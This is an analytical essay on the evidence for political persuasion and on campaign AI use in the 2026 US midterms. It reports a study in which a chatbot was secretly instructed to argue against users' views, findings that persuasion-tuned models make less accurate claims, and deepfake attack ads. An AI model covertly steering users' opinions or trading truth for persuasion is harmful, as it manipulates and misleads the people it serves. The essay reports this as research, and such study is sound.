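Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. The earlier experiments found that campaign contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points on people's choice of candidate, or about one voter in 800, with a 95% range of −0.29 to 0.55 points. The most optimistic reading of the evidence gave about one voter in 175.

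The new studies tested door-to-door conversations by Working America, a national canvassing organization that Kalla and Broockman advised without pay. Its canvassers raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016, and they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. But their conversations in the last two months of the 2016 general election had no measurable effect on average.

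Earlier contact could work, but the effect faded. In Ohio, people who talked to a canvasser in late August or early September 2016 became about 6 points more likely to support the Democratic candidate for the Senate. By election day the difference was zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters learn what they need to know from a candidate's party label, and that by November they have already heard every argument a canvasser could offer in the news.

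Campaign contact seems to work better in primaries and votes on ballot measures, which have no party labels to guide voters. The average effect was 4.5 points in primaries and 3.2 points on ballot measures, although the range for primaries includes zero. A new persuasion tool is therefore probably worth most in a primary.

These experiments measure the effect of one more contact on top of everything else the voter hears. They don't show what would happen if a campaign stopped contacting voters altogether or if a candidate changed position on an issue. Kalla and Broockman also had less evidence on television and online ads than on mail and personal contact.

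#### What better data add to a turnout drive

Support scores are most useful for getting supporters to vote, which campaigns do better than converting opponents. Suppose a conversation raises turnout by 2 points, about what Working America achieved. By the formula for net votes per reminder, a million conversations produce 8,000 net votes if 70% of the people contacted support the candidate, and 12,000 if better data raise that share to 80%.

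The analytics add 4,000 votes. But a million doorstep conversations take at least 250,000 volunteer hours, and a party with better data but too few volunteers would gain much less.

### Choosing the right voters and the right message

Working America found some persuadable voters in 2016 by running experiments early in the campaign to see which kinds of people changed their minds, then sending its canvassers to similar people. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

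Kalla and Broockman estimate the effect of the targeted conversations on the presidential race in Ohio, probably the same state, at 2.75 points (range 0.3 to 5.2). The two figures agree if the larger one measures the change in the margin. Either way, the effect is large for campaign contact. But this part of the research was not randomized, the estimate for the presidential race in North Carolina was slightly negative, and they warn that the positive results could be flukes.

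They also found no type of voter who was reliably persuadable from one election to the next. A party would have to repeat its experiments every election, so starting early would help only by giving it experience in running them.

#### One trait is enough

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested how much a campaign gains by showing different people different ads. They published the research in 2023, and MIT News described it in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people watched ads about an immigration bill or about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A computer model learned from their responses which ad worked best on which kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw a random ad, the ad that had worked best overall, or the ad the model picked for them.

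Matching ads to a single trait, such as party affiliation, made them up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding more traits, such as age and moral values, gave no further gain. The benefit differed a lot between the two issues tested and was smaller in a second experiment.

This weakens the case that a party benefits from years of collecting data. Both parties already know or can estimate most voters' party affiliation, so a latecomer could do the kind of targeting that worked. Only an early starter would have the extra information, but that kind of information added nothing. The researchers studied opinions about policies, though, not fundraising.

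#### Testing ads before they run

Campaigns also use experiments to choose between ads. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning groups paid the technology company Swayable to test their ads on random groups of people online. The archive of these tests covers 617 ads. In surveys, the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in races below the presidency in 2018, 1.2 points in such races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

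Some ads were clearly better than others. The standard deviation of their effects, or the typical difference from the average, was 1.4 points in 2018 and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two sets of 2020 races, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects a 2024 article by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues. That is roughly half the average effect.

With variation on that scale, the best of five ads would on average be almost 60% more persuasive than a typical one, assuming that ads' effects follow a bell curve. Tests don't always identify the best ad, so a campaign's actual gain would be smaller. Testing costs the same whether a campaign then spends $500,000 or $5 million on airtime, so it favors campaigns with more money. In the researchers' simulations, the richest campaigns spent around $50 less for each vote they won than the smallest ones did.

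The campaigns' lessons about which ads work did not last. Ads with certain features, such as a particular tone or type of speaker, did better in 2018 but not in 2020. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently, so a party with ten years of test results could not use them to pick next year's best ad. It would have to run new tests, and its rival could hire a testing company to do the same.

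Ads also have much smaller effects in real campaigns than in surveys, so the researchers divided the survey results by about 100 to estimate how many votes the ads would win on the air. They assumed that the effects of good and bad ads shrink in the same proportion, which nobody has tested directly.

### Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, studied the effect of removing political ads, whereas most experiments add an ad to what people already see. In the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other ads. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

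Facebook users whose feeds Meta left unchanged saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Donald Trump or donations, either overall or among Democrats or Republicans separately.

The ads mostly went to people who already agreed with them, which may explain why they had little effect. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% were meant to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than decided voters. The experiment therefore shows that the parties' actual advertising had little effect, but it is weaker evidence of what a campaign could achieve by aiming persuasive ads at undecided voters.

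Even such a large experiment can't rule out a useful edge. Allcott and colleagues estimate that $1,000 of Facebook advertising won about 14 net votes, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 30. They cite an earlier, non-randomized estimate that television wins about six votes per $1,000. Their range for donations runs from a loss to $2.21 for every dollar spent, which easily includes the profitable return that Bouton and colleagues estimated from contribution records. Facebook ads could therefore have been a good purchase for a campaign even if they had almost no effect on the election as a whole.

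### How persuasive AI is when people listen

Chatbots are very persuasive in survey experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes some AI models more persuasive than others, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training in persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener.

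These methods made the models more persuasive by getting them to bring more information into the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the same methods also made the models less accurate. A campaign that used these methods would risk having its chatbot caught making false claims.

Better instructions are very easy to copy. Training a model to persuade takes more skill, but a rival could hire someone to do it between elections. A 51% gain would be a large advantage, but it probably wouldn't last once the rival caught up.

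Earlier experiments also cast doubt on whether a party with more data about voters would get more out of AI. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages that GPT-4 tailored to a person's traits were no more persuasive than its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither tailoring nor a two-way conversation improved on a single generic message.

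Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found instead that ads matched to people's personalities worked slightly better, and estimated that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But that figure comes from people's ratings of how persuasive the ads were, not from changes in how they planned to vote. The evidence so far leans against a big gain from tailoring, though the models in these experiments are now old.

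AI has also made expert persuasion much easier to get. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts in written conversation. The best human persuaders are scarce, so a campaign that recruited them first could keep them from its rival. Any campaign can rent a chatbot, so this skill is becoming easier for rivals to copy.

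#### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

A campaign still has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid for an ad on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). Of the 8,253 users who saw it, only 73, or less than 1%, made at least two statements to the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for human persuaders. They assumed the chatbot would be as effective in a real campaign as in their survey. That is probably too generous, because paid participants were more willing to engage than people who came through the Meta ad. Campaigns would also struggle to win many votes at that price, since so few people accept the invitation.

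The table compares this estimate with the others. The $170 figure for television comes from the estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite, and the Facebook figure is converted from their 14 votes per $1,000.

| Method | Estimated cost per vote | Why the true cost may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Television ads in Texas, while they ran | Under $5 | The effect had gone a week later |
| Television ads in presidential races | About $170 | The estimate is not randomized |
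| Facebook ads in 2020 | About $71 | The range includes no effect at all |
| Human persuaders | About $100 | Field experiments near general elections find an average effect close to zero |
| AI chatbots | $48 to $74 | Few people start a conversation, and the effect may be smaller outside a survey |

AI seems to be cheaper than people, but all of these costs would rise if the persuasion faded before election day. If half of the people a campaign persuaded changed back, each vote it gained would cost twice as much, and it would lose most or all of the saving.

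### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

The best evidence on how much AI persuades in ordinary use comes from a field experiment that ended just before the 2026 midterms. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and voice features like those of commercial chatbots. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight more weeks.

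One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the chatbot without those instructions. The rest also used the ordinary chatbot, but ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The secret arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the secret arguments would have moved about 1% of voters, which is too small an effect to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved about 21%.

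Velez and colleagues ran other tests with the same AI models, which show how much the size of the effect depends on the setting.

| Setting | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One conversation about basic income, paid online survey, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.815 |
| The same, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.560 |
| One open conversation at the end of the field experiment | 0.36 |
| A conversation about social media that participants were paid to have | 0.168 |
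| The same, three weeks later | 0.101 |
| Eight weeks of secret arguments | 0.034 |

About 60% of the effect of the social media conversation remained after three weeks, so the effects of AI persuasion may last longer than those of Perry's television ads. But the conversation was not about candidates, and nobody was campaigning on the other side. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that persuasion about candidates would fade faster as an election approached.

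Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference between secret and open persuasion. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade. This happened even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page after five weeks to create more openings.

But people who did hear the arguments didn't move much either. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were passing remarks in conversations about something else, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

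Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but a company that tried this on millions of customers could lose some of them.

The experiment probably overstates how much the same approach could change people's choice of candidate, because most people have weak opinions about basic income and the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot. But the researchers deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to.

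An AI company that secretly steers its chatbot would control a channel, which is different from having an early lead in using one. A campaign would normally have to invite voters to talk to its own chatbot, and they may resent that too. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain, when asked to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them, reacted more negatively to attempts at persuasion and to the use of AI.

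People rarely bring up politics with chatbots on their own. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and people asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

If 0.9% of people who see an invitation talk to the chatbot, as with Chen and colleagues' ad, and an open conversation changes the votes of 21% of them, the invitation changes the votes of about 0.19% of the people who see it. That is close to the one voter in 800, or 0.125%, that Kalla and Broockman estimate for ordinary campaign contact. The comparison is rough, since it combines different experiments and a little-known policy with well-known candidates. But it shows how a very persuasive tool could win about as many votes per person reached as a leaflet.

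### From a better tool to votes

Suppose a state has 5 million voters and a campaign reaches 40% of them, or 2 million people. With its old methods, contact makes people 0.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the candidate, which produces 10,000 votes. A new tool raises the effect to 0.6 points, or 12,000 votes, so the tool is worth 2,000 votes. If half of the effect fades before election day, the tool is worth 1,000.

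In general:

Extra votes = voters × share reached × gain in the effect of contact × share of the effect that lasts

An effect of 0.5 points is close to the top of Kalla and Broockman's range for general elections. The table shows the results with their best guess as the starting effect of contact instead.

| | Effect without the tool | Effect with the tool | Extra votes if all of it lasts | Extra votes if half of it lasts |
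|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contact, tool improves it by 20% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Average contact, tool improves it by 20% | 0.125 points | 0.15 points | 500 | 250 |
| Average contact, tool improves it by 70% | 0.125 points | 0.2125 points | 1,750 | 875 |

The 70% gain in the last row is the largest that Tappin and colleagues found from targeting. It adds fewer votes than the 20% gain in the first row because it improves a weaker kind of contact.

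If everyone the tool persuades would otherwise have voted for the rival, 2,000 extra votes change the margin by 4,000, or 0.08% of the votes in the state. Very few statewide races are that close, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

The first mover keeps the 2,000-vote edge only until the rival gets the same tool. Suppose that after two full election cycles the rival's version has an effect of 0.58 points, while the first mover's version still has an effect of 0.6 points because that campaign has used it longer. If both campaigns reach 2 million people, the lasting edge is 400 votes.

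Neither campaign would be likely to notice the difference. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 points would need about 3.9 million voters for each tool, or 7.8 million in all, more than the state has. Adjusting for people's past voting would reduce that number considerably, but probably not below several hundred thousand. Detecting the later difference of 0.02 points would take 25 times as many people. A party could have the better tool for years without being able to prove it, and could just as easily be wrong in believing that it had the better tool.

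## Surveys and advertising counts of AI use in the 2026 midterms

Republicans used AI more than Democrats in the 2026 campaign, but the gap was much larger in advertising than among consultants. About half of Democratic consultants were using AI every day by March, not very far behind Republican consultants. By mid-October, Republican sponsors had spent at least seven times as much as Democratic sponsors on ads that used AI.

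### How often consultants used AI

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade body for people who sell services to campaigns, surveyed its members online from March 7 to 15, 2026. Of the 213 who answered, 45% were Democrats and 45% were Republicans. The table shows the results by party from AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), which also gives figures from a similar survey in spring 2025.

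| | Democrats, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work every day | 28% | 49% | 44% | 64% |
| Find it very effective in their work | 19% | 31% | 31% | 40% |
| Think its recent role in campaigns was mostly positive | 13% | 21% | 43% | 56% |
| Expect its future impact on campaigns to be positive | 17% | 27% | 51% | 59% |

Daily use rose by about 20 points in both parties, so the gap between them hardly changed. The gap looks small when measured in time, though. By March 2026, 49% of Democrats were using AI daily, a larger share than among Republicans a year earlier. If Republican use rose steadily between the two surveys, it passed 49% around July 2025, which puts Democrats about eight months behind. By comparison, the rival party took four years to follow on radio and on television spots.

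The eight-month lag is a rough estimate. Only about 96 people from each party answered, so even if they were a random sample, the true gap in daily use could be anywhere from 1 to 29 points, and the lag anywhere from a couple of weeks to more than a year. The sample was not random, because members chose whether to reply. Some of the rise since the 2025 survey may also come from asking different people, since 61 of its 200 respondents were lapsed members (AAPC Foundation, 2025).

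Daily use is also a crude measure, because a consultant who asks a chatbot to summarize the news each morning counts as a daily user. When the AAPC asked about more advanced uses, such as custom tools or AI built into the working day, 60% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats reported one, a gap about half as wide as the one in daily use.

### What campaigns used it for

In May 2026 four newsletter writers and consultants, including Katie Harbath of Anchor Change and the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, ran a second, smaller survey. They questioned 68 campaign professionals online, roughly equal numbers from each party. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 86% of the Democrats said AI would be essential to staying competitive within the next one or two election cycles, compared with 65% of the Republicans.

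The published percentages fit a sample of 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans, which would make this 24 Democrats against 20 Republicans. With numbers that small, the true difference could be anything from zero to about 42 points, which is too uncertain to conclude that Democrats in general are more convinced of AI's importance.

The differences in what people used AI for are larger.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
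|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails, fundraising copy and speeches | 50% | 71% |
| Ad creative | 39% | 68% |
| Generating images, video or audio | 25% | 61% |
| Research, including on opponents | 68% | 58% |
| Custom or internal tools | 29% | 23% |

The 36-point gap in generating images, video or audio is too wide to be due to chance, even with so few people. The smaller gaps in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

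The two surveys also gave conflicting results by party. In the AAPC survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use ChatGPT (77% to 67%). In the Anchor Change survey two months later, Republicans were more likely to use it (74% to 43%). The AAPC found that 14% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats used an AI tool custom-built for politics, while Anchor Change found Democrats slightly ahead. Preferences may have changed in two months, but more likely the surveys reached different people. Readers of newsletters about campaign technology are probably more enthusiastic about it than the average consultant.

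Democrats in the AAPC survey were pessimistic about AI's effect on campaigns, while most Democrats in the Anchor Change survey called AI essential. These findings are compatible, because a person can dislike what AI does to politics and still believe that every campaign needs it.

Respondents in both surveys mostly used AI for internal work. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (2026) reports that 77% of the 68 professionals used AI to increase production and about two-thirds used it for research and news monitoring, but only 23% used it to target voters. Harbath told the magazine that "they're mainly using it for behind the scenes stuff". When the AAPC asked consultants how AI had been most valuable, 38% mentioned drafting proposals and internal documents, and 16% mentioned creating videos, graphics or ad copy.

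Some Republican uses were more ambitious. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a service that uses AI agents to simulate voters. Campaigns can poll these simulated voters about a candidate or test ads on them. Republicans were also using a program that scans social media for shifts in opinion. The people who praised these tools to Axios were using them, and nobody offered a comparison with real polls. The committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns said it was using AI to find new small donors. This use is the most likely to have a lasting benefit, because the party keeps the donors' names on its own list, while a Democratic campaign could presumably hire a similar polling service.

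Campaign accounts show very little of this AI use. In the 2026 cycle, 39 congressional candidates reported paying for a subscription to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Yet 82% of the consultants in the AAPC survey said their firms paid for AI tools. When a firm pays for the tools, its clients' accounts show only a consulting bill.

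### How researchers count AI-generated ads

Advertising is easier to count because it is public. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. It published three counts in 2026.

| Counted by | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
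|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The May figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Independents and groups campaigning on issues ran the remaining ads. Republicans accounted for 83% of the spending in September and 88% in October, which leaves at most about $16 million for everyone else, including Democrats.

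Deck credits the post-election total of $187 million to Loreben Tuquero, a reporter at the journalism institute Poynter, but does not explain in the note how it was calculated. The total is reported as more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which fits Wesleyan's figure for that year, so it may well continue Wesleyan's series. If so, sponsors spent about $50 million on AI ads in the last three weeks.

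Wesleyan's researchers find the ads by following news reports about AI in advertising, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and using reports from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. Their staff also flag ads that look AI-made, and the team then tries to confirm that AI was used. AdImpact estimates how much each sponsor spent to run the ad.

This method misses a lot. Federal law does not require a label on AI-generated ads, and only 30 states require some sort of disclaimer. Ridout and Franz (2026), the group's co-directors, blame this patchwork for the many unlabeled ads in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. If an ad has no label or news coverage, somebody has to notice that it used AI. Franz said in May that the project catches obvious deepfakes, meaning realistic fake footage of real people, but misses subtler uses. His example of an obvious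 deepfake was an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

The undercount also changed during the year. In May the staff had only just begun checking ads themselves, so some of the later growth in the count came from more thorough searching. The change in method probably also explains part of the fall in the share of ads with disclaimers, because a count that starts with labeled ads will find a high proportion of labels. But 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April, so use itself was growing fast.

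The dollar figures exaggerate AI's role in one respect, because they include the whole cost of running an ad no matter how little of it AI made. Sponsors may use AI to create an entire fake speech or, as Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, just to replace stock footage of a handshake.

The count may miss a larger share of Democratic ads than Republican ones, because journalists write about fake footage of an opponent more readily than about a generated background, and Democrats may have mostly made small edits. In the Anchor Change survey, Republicans were less than twice as likely as Democrats to use AI for ad creative, yet they ran almost seven times as many of the identified ads. That difference suggests an uneven undercount, but the survey measured how many people used AI, not how many ads they made with it. Axios also reported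 in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, weren't using AI in ads at all. The Republican lead is too large for missed ads to explain all of it.

### Why Republicans ran more of them

Travis Ridout, Wesleyan's other co-director, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. Republican leaders, especially President Trump, have supported AI, so Republican voters are more likely to accept it in ads. The White House also set an example by posting AI-generated images that praise Trump and mock his critics. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, defended a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

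Under this explanation, the adoption lead came from a difference in willingness, since Democratic ad-makers could buy the same video tools at any time and held back only because they expected disapproval. Their concern had some basis. In an October poll by the AAPC's foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Campaigns that had decided against AI video could change their minds within weeks if Republican ads seemed to be working.

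### What the Republican defeat can show

The party that ran most of the AI ads lost 44 House seats. If the ads changed the result by ten seats in either direction, the party would have lost 34 or 54 without them. Both numbers are within the range of past midterm losses, so the seat count can't show whether the ads helped or hurt.

Still, AI ads are unlikely to have given Republicans a large edge, because they were a small part of the advertising. By October 11, Republican sponsors had spent about $121 million on identified AI ads over the whole cycle. In the two weeks before that date, advertisers spent $267 million for Republican Senate candidates, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). If AI ads were a tenth of all Republican advertising and each dollar spent on them were 20% more effective than a dollar spent on ordinary ads, Republican advertising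 as a whole would be 2% more effective. Under the contest formula, that would raise the chance of winning an even race from 50% to 50.5%.

The advantage could also be financial, since Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper to make. Wesleyan's October count implies about 178 Republican AI ads. If AI saved $30,000 on each, which is a guess, the Republican side saved $5.3 million, or 2% of Senate ad spending in those two weeks. That would be a real advantage, but it could not be detected from election results.

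Spending also complicates the comparison. The Democratic side spent $196 million on Senate races in the same two weeks, $70 million less than the Republican side. If Republicans had done well in November, the extra money would have been as good an explanation as AI. The dollar gap overstates the difference in what viewers saw, because Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more for each ad. Broadcast television carried 146,000 Republican spots and 122,000 Democratic ones.

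The ad count also excludes the internal work that both parties did with AI. If simulated polls helped a Republican campaign choose its message, or faster research helped a Democratic one, the election result includes that effect, but no one can separate it from the effect of the ads.

### The Texas Senate race

James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate seat, was a frequent target of AI-generated attacks. In June, Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, described an online ad with millions of views in which Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, showed Talarico in a dress singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban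 such deepfakes through legislation.

Talarico won even though his side was badly outspent, but the attack ads may still have lost him votes. From September 28 to October 11, advertisers spent $96 million on the race, and only 27% of it supported him. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, explains in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in viewers who know the footage is fake. Because of the ads, Talarico could have won by less than he would have without them.

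The attacks may even have been a sign of his strength. Groups spend money against candidates who might win, so strong Democrats will tend to face more AI ads than weak ones. A simple comparison would therefore make the ads look useless or harmful.

Paxton also had weaknesses. The Texas House impeached him in 2023, though the state Senate acquitted him, and in May he had to defeat the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, in a runoff. Candidates from both parties and their allies spent more than $164 million on the primaries for the seat. Paxton's own campaign spent little on advertising in the general election. It put $0.7 million into the two weeks to October 11, compared with $16.6 million from Talarico's, and outside groups spent $74 million.

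Democrats won every statewide office in Texas, so comparing Talarico's share of the vote with those of other Democrats on the same ballot would be more informative. They faced the same national mood and nearly the same voters. If he ran well behind candidates who had faced no AI attacks, the ads might have hurt him. But the difference would also include the effects of Paxton, all the ordinary advertising, and Talarico himself.

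### Democratic rules and signs of convergence

The DNC barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini to write code, analyze data and do other tasks. An official told Axios that the committee chose Gemini because it works well with the DNC's existing tools, and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under the new policy. Democratic strategist Larry Huynh still saw much more skepticism about AI in his own party than among Republicans.

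In the Anchor Change survey, 32% of Democratic professionals had a formal AI policy, compared with 10% of Republicans, while 21% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans had no policy at all. A policy can slow a campaign down, but it can also make staff more willing to use a tool because they know which data they may put into it. This matters for voter files because consumer versions of AI products often train on what users type, while business versions don't.

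Training for progressives had moved beyond chatbots by the spring. Anchor Change describes a demonstration run by Higher Ground Labs, which backs progressive campaign technology. In one system under development, a canvasser records a voice memo after a doorstep conversation. An AI agent, software that carries out several steps by itself, then transcribes the memo, labels it by topic, writes the voter a message in the candidate's style and queues it for sending. Run for Something, which recruits young progressive candidates, built a tool that shows campaigns what chatbots tell voters about their candidates.

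The parties' internal use of AI is therefore growing at about the same pace, with Democrats somewhat behind. Their public use had not converged by the election. Republicans' share of the identified ads rose from 70% in May to 81% in October, and Deck's post-election figure is 90%. The two-cycle test has probably begun for internal work, since nearly half of Democratic consultants used AI daily by March 2026, which is surely use at scale. Their second full cycle after that ends in November 2030.

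The canvassing system deserves the most attention because it would add to a party's records of its own contacts with voters, which a rival can't buy. If it works, Democrats could be first in the part of campaigning where an early start is hardest to copy. But in March only 13% of consultants were actively using AI agents in their work, and the AAPC did not publish that figure by party.

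## The argument that AI will favour one side

In October 2025, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier predicted on Schneier on Security that the gap between the parties in AI use would widen and could give one side a systematic advantage, provided AI delivered on at least part of its promise to automate campaign work and make it more effective.

They did not predict that the advantage would last, and they attributed the gap more to political circumstances than to ideology, citing a June 2025 poll in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI. They suggested that Democrats could use AI to gather voters' opinions on a very large scale and build a platform from them. In a companion essay on Schneier on Security, *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, they wrote that "we can't know for sure" what the net result would be, and that the uses that mattered most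 in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.

Some Republican strategists are more confident. *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026) quotes Eric Wilson as saying "Professionally we have an advantage" because Republicans are willing to take risks with AI. A spokeswoman for the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns said that AI could save thousands of dollars and hours or days of work.

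Democrats disagree about whether to use AI in their campaigns. Higher Ground Labs, the progressive technology investor, says that Democrats "can — and must" use it responsibly, and the ad maker Julian Mulvey told Weigel that they should use it in ads. Others expect a backlash against AI ads. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that in October Democrats were shunning AI ads and pointing to the Republican ones as a sign that voters can't trust Republicans.

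For AI to favor one party for long, four things have to be true:

1. One party uses AI more than the other.
2. Using it brings a net gain, after subtracting the votes it loses among people who dislike AI.
3. The other party can't copy it soon.
4. Other differences between the parties, such as money and the national mood, don't swamp the gain.

An advantage in a single election requires less than this, because it only has to last until election day. The 2026 evidence already supports the claim about use, at least for advertising, where Republicans ran 80% to 90% of the identified AI ads. The other three claims are harder to establish.

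### Does AI help on balance?

Voters trust messages less when they know that AI generated them, according to studies cited in the Washington Post article excerpted on Slashdot. But Higher Ground Labs' *AI Image Generation for Political Campaigns* links to the group's summary of a randomized study, which says that AI does not make an ad less persuasive. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign AI, so it has a reason to favour that result. Both findings can be true if the harm comes from knowing that AI made the ad rather than from anything visible in it.

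In that case the net gain depends on how many viewers know that AI made the ad. Suppose a million people see an AI-generated ad, and its low cost lets the campaign win 1,000 more votes than an ordinary ad would have won on the same budget. Suppose also that the campaign would lose 2,000 votes if every viewer knew. By October 2026, about 27% of the identified AI ads carried a disclaimer. If 27% of viewers know, the campaign loses 540 votes and is still 460 ahead. It breaks even if half of them know and ends up 1,000 votes behind if they all do.

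The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why campaigns would rather not disclose their use of AI, and why a disclosure law covering every state could turn a gain into a loss. They also suggest that the two parties could get different results from the same tool. Weigel reports that AI "slop" provokes a backlash among progressives but not among conservatives. If so, the same ad would hurt a Democratic campaign more than a Republican one.

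With AI text messages, the problem is instead that few people want to talk. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that answer voters' questions in a candidate's name. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells this service, said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which means that 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. That is close to the 0.9% of users who accepted a chatbot's invitation in the experiment on Meta's platforms, and a vendor is unlikely to understate how many people use its service.

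#### AI as a campaign issue

Democrats also campaigned against the AI industry itself. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertising about what it calls tech accountability. Democratic campaigns used the theme in 125 of them and Republican campaigns in 28. Spending on these ads was about $60 million by some estimates.

Tech Oversight, which advocates tougher regulation of technology companies, did not measure whether the ads won votes. It argues that the theme must have tested well because campaigns test their messages before spending heavily. That is reasonable, though campaigns also copy each other. It searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "surveillance", and many of the ads it found were about electricity bills, tax breaks or donations, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular.

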